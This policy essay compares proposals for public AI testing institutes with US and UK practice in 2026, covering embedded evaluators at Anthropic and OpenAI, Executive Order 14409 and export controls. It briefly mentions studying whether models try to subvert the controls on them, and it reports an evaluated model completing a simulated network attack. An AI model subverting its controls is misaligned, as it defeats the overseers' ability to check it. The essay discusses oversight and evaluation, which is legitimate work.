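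An official inquiry can give the public a usable account of who failed, even when the incident involves foreign espionage and a company's private systems. Egan and her co-authors describe the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that examined how Chinese state hackers got into US government email through Microsoft's cloud in 2023. Microsoft had published an incorrect explanation of the cause. In its public report of April 2024, the board called the company's security culture "inadequate" and blamed a series of avoidable errors. But the board's members worked part-time, it could not compel companies to hand over evidence, and it completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members.

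For work that must stay secret, Egan and colleagues want regular reports to Congress on AI security risks. Legislators can ask whether a programme is worth its cost, but few could spot a badly designed experiment. Allies could, and if a British team repeated an American test without first seeing the result, the two governments would have something close to scientific review without publishing anything. Zelikow and colleagues do not propose this, though their coalition would make it possible. They also do not say who decides what to classify, or when a secret finding should become public. Setting a date to review each classified finding would help a little, since many software flaws stop being dangerous once they are fixed.

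### The allied inner group

Zelikow and colleagues want a coalition to do the most sensitive work because the industry is already international. The companies' staff, suppliers and data centres are spread over many countries, and allies can pool expertise, energy and capital. The US and UK institutes had signed a cooperation agreement and begun testing models together, so Zelikow and colleagues would start with that partnership and expand it.

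Zelikow and his co-authors advise against simply adopting the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance grew out of cooperation on intercepted signals in the Second World War, which is a poor reason to choose partners for testing AI, though it has long experience of building trust across borders and catching spies. They would choose countries that are "ready, willing, and able", and only a few governments may be able to guard the work properly. The history of nuclear weapons suggests that the choice will cause quarrels. Britain and the United States worked closely on the bomb during the war, fell out over sharing its secrets and later made up, and Washington then argued for years over what to share with France and West Germany.

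China would stay outside this inner group. In the Hoover Institution interview, Zelikow said that the United States could talk to the Chinese about general AI safety and about a group of countries that supply the technology, but could not include them in work on the most dangerous capabilities and how to counter them. The 2024 report compares the wider group to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which countries coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. The report would also welcome China in scientific assessments of AI. This arrangement lets rivals discuss accidents without showing each other their weapons research. But each side may suspect that the other's secret evaluations are a weapons programme, and the proposal offers no way to reassure them.

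### Private assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026 two developers let outside evaluators work inside their offices, which might seem to spare the government some of this trouble. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the technical reason for working on site. Outsiders used to test a nearly finished model shortly before release, too late to catch failures like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testing the model alone cannot reveal them.

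Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving METR staff employee-like access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Dmytro Sizov (2026) described the terms of the access in an article for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

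These terms are a clear improvement on an older agreement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR under that agreement, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers saw only the company's internal report, not the evidence behind it.

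More access has led to more redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the gaps. It could also disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Publishing that disagreement is a real sign of independence, though readers have to take much of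 the reasoning on trust.

OpenAI's arrangements are tighter. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about such limits. Transluce's staff get six weeks, and OpenAI approves each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information.

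Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one, so the public will learn least about the kind of model that reached Hugging Face. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes credible assessors doing useful work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow.

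Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, is much harsher. Writing a month before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges argued that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it assesses, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR says that it is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, though companies also give it access to their models. The social ties are a weaker objection than they look, because a government institute would recruit from the same small community. The lack of authority is more serious. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but banks have no power to remove those examiners.

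Even a government institute may not get to test a model before release if its access is voluntary. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the UK institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had tested the previous version.

Zelikow and colleagues would accept private testing as long as public assessors could judge it for themselves. An official who reads only METR's published assessment cannot do that, because the most informative evidence is redacted. The intermediary could do it if it received the full version. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep information from other developers, and the intermediary's duty to guard company secrets is meant to address that concern. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and sending the government a second copy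 would take almost no extra effort. The officials receiving it would still need the skill to question a method and repeat a test, which Egan's hundred staff could do. Adversary evaluation would remain with the government however good the private reviews became, because no hostile state will give METR inside access.

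## How the US and UK institutes compare with the proposal

The US and UK institutes were little more than a year old when the proposal appeared in December 2024. Zelikow and his co-authors praised them as "brilliantly improvised" responses to fast progress in industry. The two governments had signed a memorandum of understanding, and their institutes had begun testing unreleased models from three leading companies. Britain also had a process for working with its security services, and Zelikow and his co-authors thought it might be ahead of the United States in sensitive evaluations.

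The American equivalent was only weeks old. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 made the US institute a hub that could do classified work with the security agencies, and required several reports in 2025. The memorandum would keep the force of law unless the next president rescinded it. Zelikow and colleagues expected the incoming Trump administration to reaffirm at least the mission of studying hostile tools.

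Part of that mission survived, but the US institute did not remain the centre of the government's classified work on AI and hacking. When President Trump set up classified testing of AI models in June 2026, his order neither mentioned nor revoked the memorandum. It did not name the institute either, and it gave the deciding role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks.

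### The US institute under three names

The institute began with a small group of prominent researchers. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists Paul Christiano as head of AI safety and Rob Reich as a senior adviser, along with a head of international engagement. By February 2025 the institute's survival was in doubt. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the new administration was targeting it in mass dismissals of recently hired federal workers. Fortune (2025) judged that the institute was "effectively done for" and put the expected cuts at its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), at up to 500 of roughly 3,400 employees.

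This was too pessimistic. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The center kept its work on national-security risks and began assessing adversaries' AI systems. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, finding that they lagged behind American models in performance and security. Such tests are a relatively simple form of adversary evaluation, because anyone could download the models. They reveal little about what the Chinese military could build with its own data.

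By May 2026, the US institute also had agreements to test models from more of the leading developers than when Zelikow and colleagues wrote. Axios reported that month, in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, that the institute had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

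The institute's second renaming was unrelated to its work. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The US center's budget stayed small, at $10 million a year according to an Associated Press report of November 8, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That is about a sixth of what Egan and colleagues recommended. At their estimated cost per employee, it would pay for 29 people, with nothing left for computers or contracts. Five testing agreements are a lot for a body of that size to use well.

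The US institute's leadership has also been unstable. According to the Associated Press, the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the next director, Chris Fall, left in July. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Most of it concerns defending computer systems from AI-assisted attack, but Section 3 deals with access to frontier models. The order gave several agencies 60 days to do two things.

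They had to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department only advises, through the head of NIST. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

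The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. This period therefore ends when the first of these partners gets the model, which may be well before the public does. The staged release is meant to let defenders, such as the operators of critical infrastructure, use a powerful model before attackers can.

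A month is enough to run a prepared set of tests with the safeguards on and off. It is probably too short for the further training that Zelikow and colleagues wanted, on data an enemy would likely have, and certainly too short to repair the systems a model turns out to threaten. The classified benchmark covers only hacking, and the order sets up no comparable test for biological weapons or loss of control. Testing for those dangers is left to the institute, with its $10 million, or to any other agency that takes an interest.

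The defensive half of the order is closer to the 2024 proposal. It creates a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Zelikow and colleagues had asked for threat assessment to lead to countermeasures and preparedness of this kind.

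Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Critics doubt that this means much in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same view in June, citing the shutdown of Anthropic's models and the apparent limiting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request.

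Legally, the clause clearly prevents the NSA from using Section 3 to forbid a release. But it restricts only that section, and other parts of the order leave agencies' existing powers unchanged. A company that has seen the government use one of those powers to stop a competitor's product might not feel free to decline.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by its deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went over it with companies. Axios also reported that there was no plan to publish it and that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

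On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework, and pressure to publish it was growing. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported that federal agencies had been sued over the secrecy, which the advocacy group Protect Democracy had criticised. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, described a coalition of groups from left and right that wanted the text published, and noted that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

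The order requires secrecy for the cyber benchmark but not for the framework. Keeping the benchmark secret is easy to defend because the test questions could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. Publishing the framework's rules on who qualifies, how long a review takes and who sees the results would help an attacker very little. Small developers need those rules to plan a release, and outsiders could use them to check whether officials treat companies alike.

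The government has also said little about who takes part. In *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August that the NSA had a key role in the testing programme and that its deputy director would not name the participating companies. The NSA wants access to every model, which is consistent with the 2024 proposal, though Zelikow and colleagues pictured civilian institutes asking for it.

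### The export order of June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the order, and almost two months before the framework was ready, the Commerce Department used a different legal tool to take Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the tool as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter covered even foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen staff.

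Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government never published the letter. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how serious the danger was. The advocacy site The Standing (2026) relays an objection, apparently from Anthropic, that the case involved only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export-control law a strained fit, partly because the administration had itself rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

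In the case The Standing describes, a permanent team of assessors who had already tested Fable 5 and its competitors could have told the Commerce Secretary within a day or two how much the model added to what an attacker could get elsewhere. They could also have said whether a better filter would fix the problem, and whether nationality was relevant, since an American criminal with a hacking tool is as dangerous as a foreign one.

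But the government did have some expertise through the US institute, which had a renewed agreement with Anthropic. It is not publicly known whether anyone at the Commerce Department, which houses the institute, asked for its opinion. If nobody did, the government lacked a procedure for putting evaluators' findings in front of the official with the power to act, and more evaluators would not have changed the outcome. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

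The letter also illustrates the coalition problem that Zelikow and colleagues had foreseen with arms-export rules. On its face, a ban on access by any foreign person applied to British government testers as well as hostile spies, unless a licence exempted them.

### The halt to publication

In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told the US institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the executive order. The pause outlasted the order's deadlines. Congress began asking about it in August, and in November the Associated Press found that the institute still had not resumed publishing its research.

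An institute that tests models without publishing its findings can still warn officials. But it cannot achieve most of what the 2024 proposal expected of product evaluation, which depended on published findings to influence courts and the public.

The Associated Press also reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that officials had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and money. Both could happen, but the danger to the institute's independence comes mainly from the informality, because outsiders can't tell who asked for a change to a finding or why.

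The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the institute. It said that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and that he would ensure continued US leadership. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, says the Force's job is to carry out the voluntary accord that six developers signed in September. Under the plan, the director of national intelligence may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Without strong public assessors to check it, such an organisation would leave companies to judge their own compliance.

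### The UK institute

Britain's institute grew out of a government taskforce in 2023 and has stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The institute kept its work on severe risks, set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, and promised to work more closely with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. These changes moved it towards the security agenda of Zelikow and colleagues but did not put a security agency in charge.

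The Associated Press puts the British institute's budget at about eight times the American institute's, or roughly $80 million a year. That is more than Egan and colleagues wanted for the United States, although the UK has far fewer frontier developers. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, so it comes much closer to the competent public examiner the proposal describes.

The institute also publishes evaluations, such as its April 2026 report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, but the institute cautioned that its test network lacked the active defenders a real one might have.

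The UK institute has limited access to models because it has no statutory power to demand them and most of the companies it needs are American. Ticong reports that the institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release, which shows how quickly an arrangement based on goodwill can lapse. The American framework is secret, and Axios could not establish in August whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. The British government did not respond to Axios's questions. A coalition in which one member decides when the other may see the models is much weaker than the one Zelikow and colleagues proposed.

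Legislation could change the American position on access. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require companies to undergo third-party audits. This would make testing compulsory, but it wouldn't necessarily improve the government's own ability to test models.

| | Proposal of December 2024 | United States, late 2026 | United Kingdom, late 2026 |
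|---|---|---|---|
| Lead body | Civilian institutes, with help from security agencies | NSA for classified cyber tests; civilian institute for agreements with developers | Civilian institute in the science department |
| Access | Before release, especially for open weights; continuing access to the most advanced models | Voluntary, up to 30 days for covered models; the unpublished framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models | Voluntary; no test of Mythos 5.1 before release |
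| Staff and money | Enough public experts to avoid dependence on companies; no cost estimate | $10 million a year; acting director only | More than 100 technical staff; roughly $80 million a year |
| Adversary evaluation | A major programme, including models built to do harm | Tests of Chinese models; no public programme of building hostile ones | Research on misuse; no public programme of building hostile models |
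| Classified work | Shared within a small allied group | Cyber benchmark under the NSA; allied role unclear | Established links with the security services |
| Publication | Prompt public analyses and guidance on products | Paused since June 2026; framework unpublished as of mid-October | Continuing, including the Mythos Preview evaluation |
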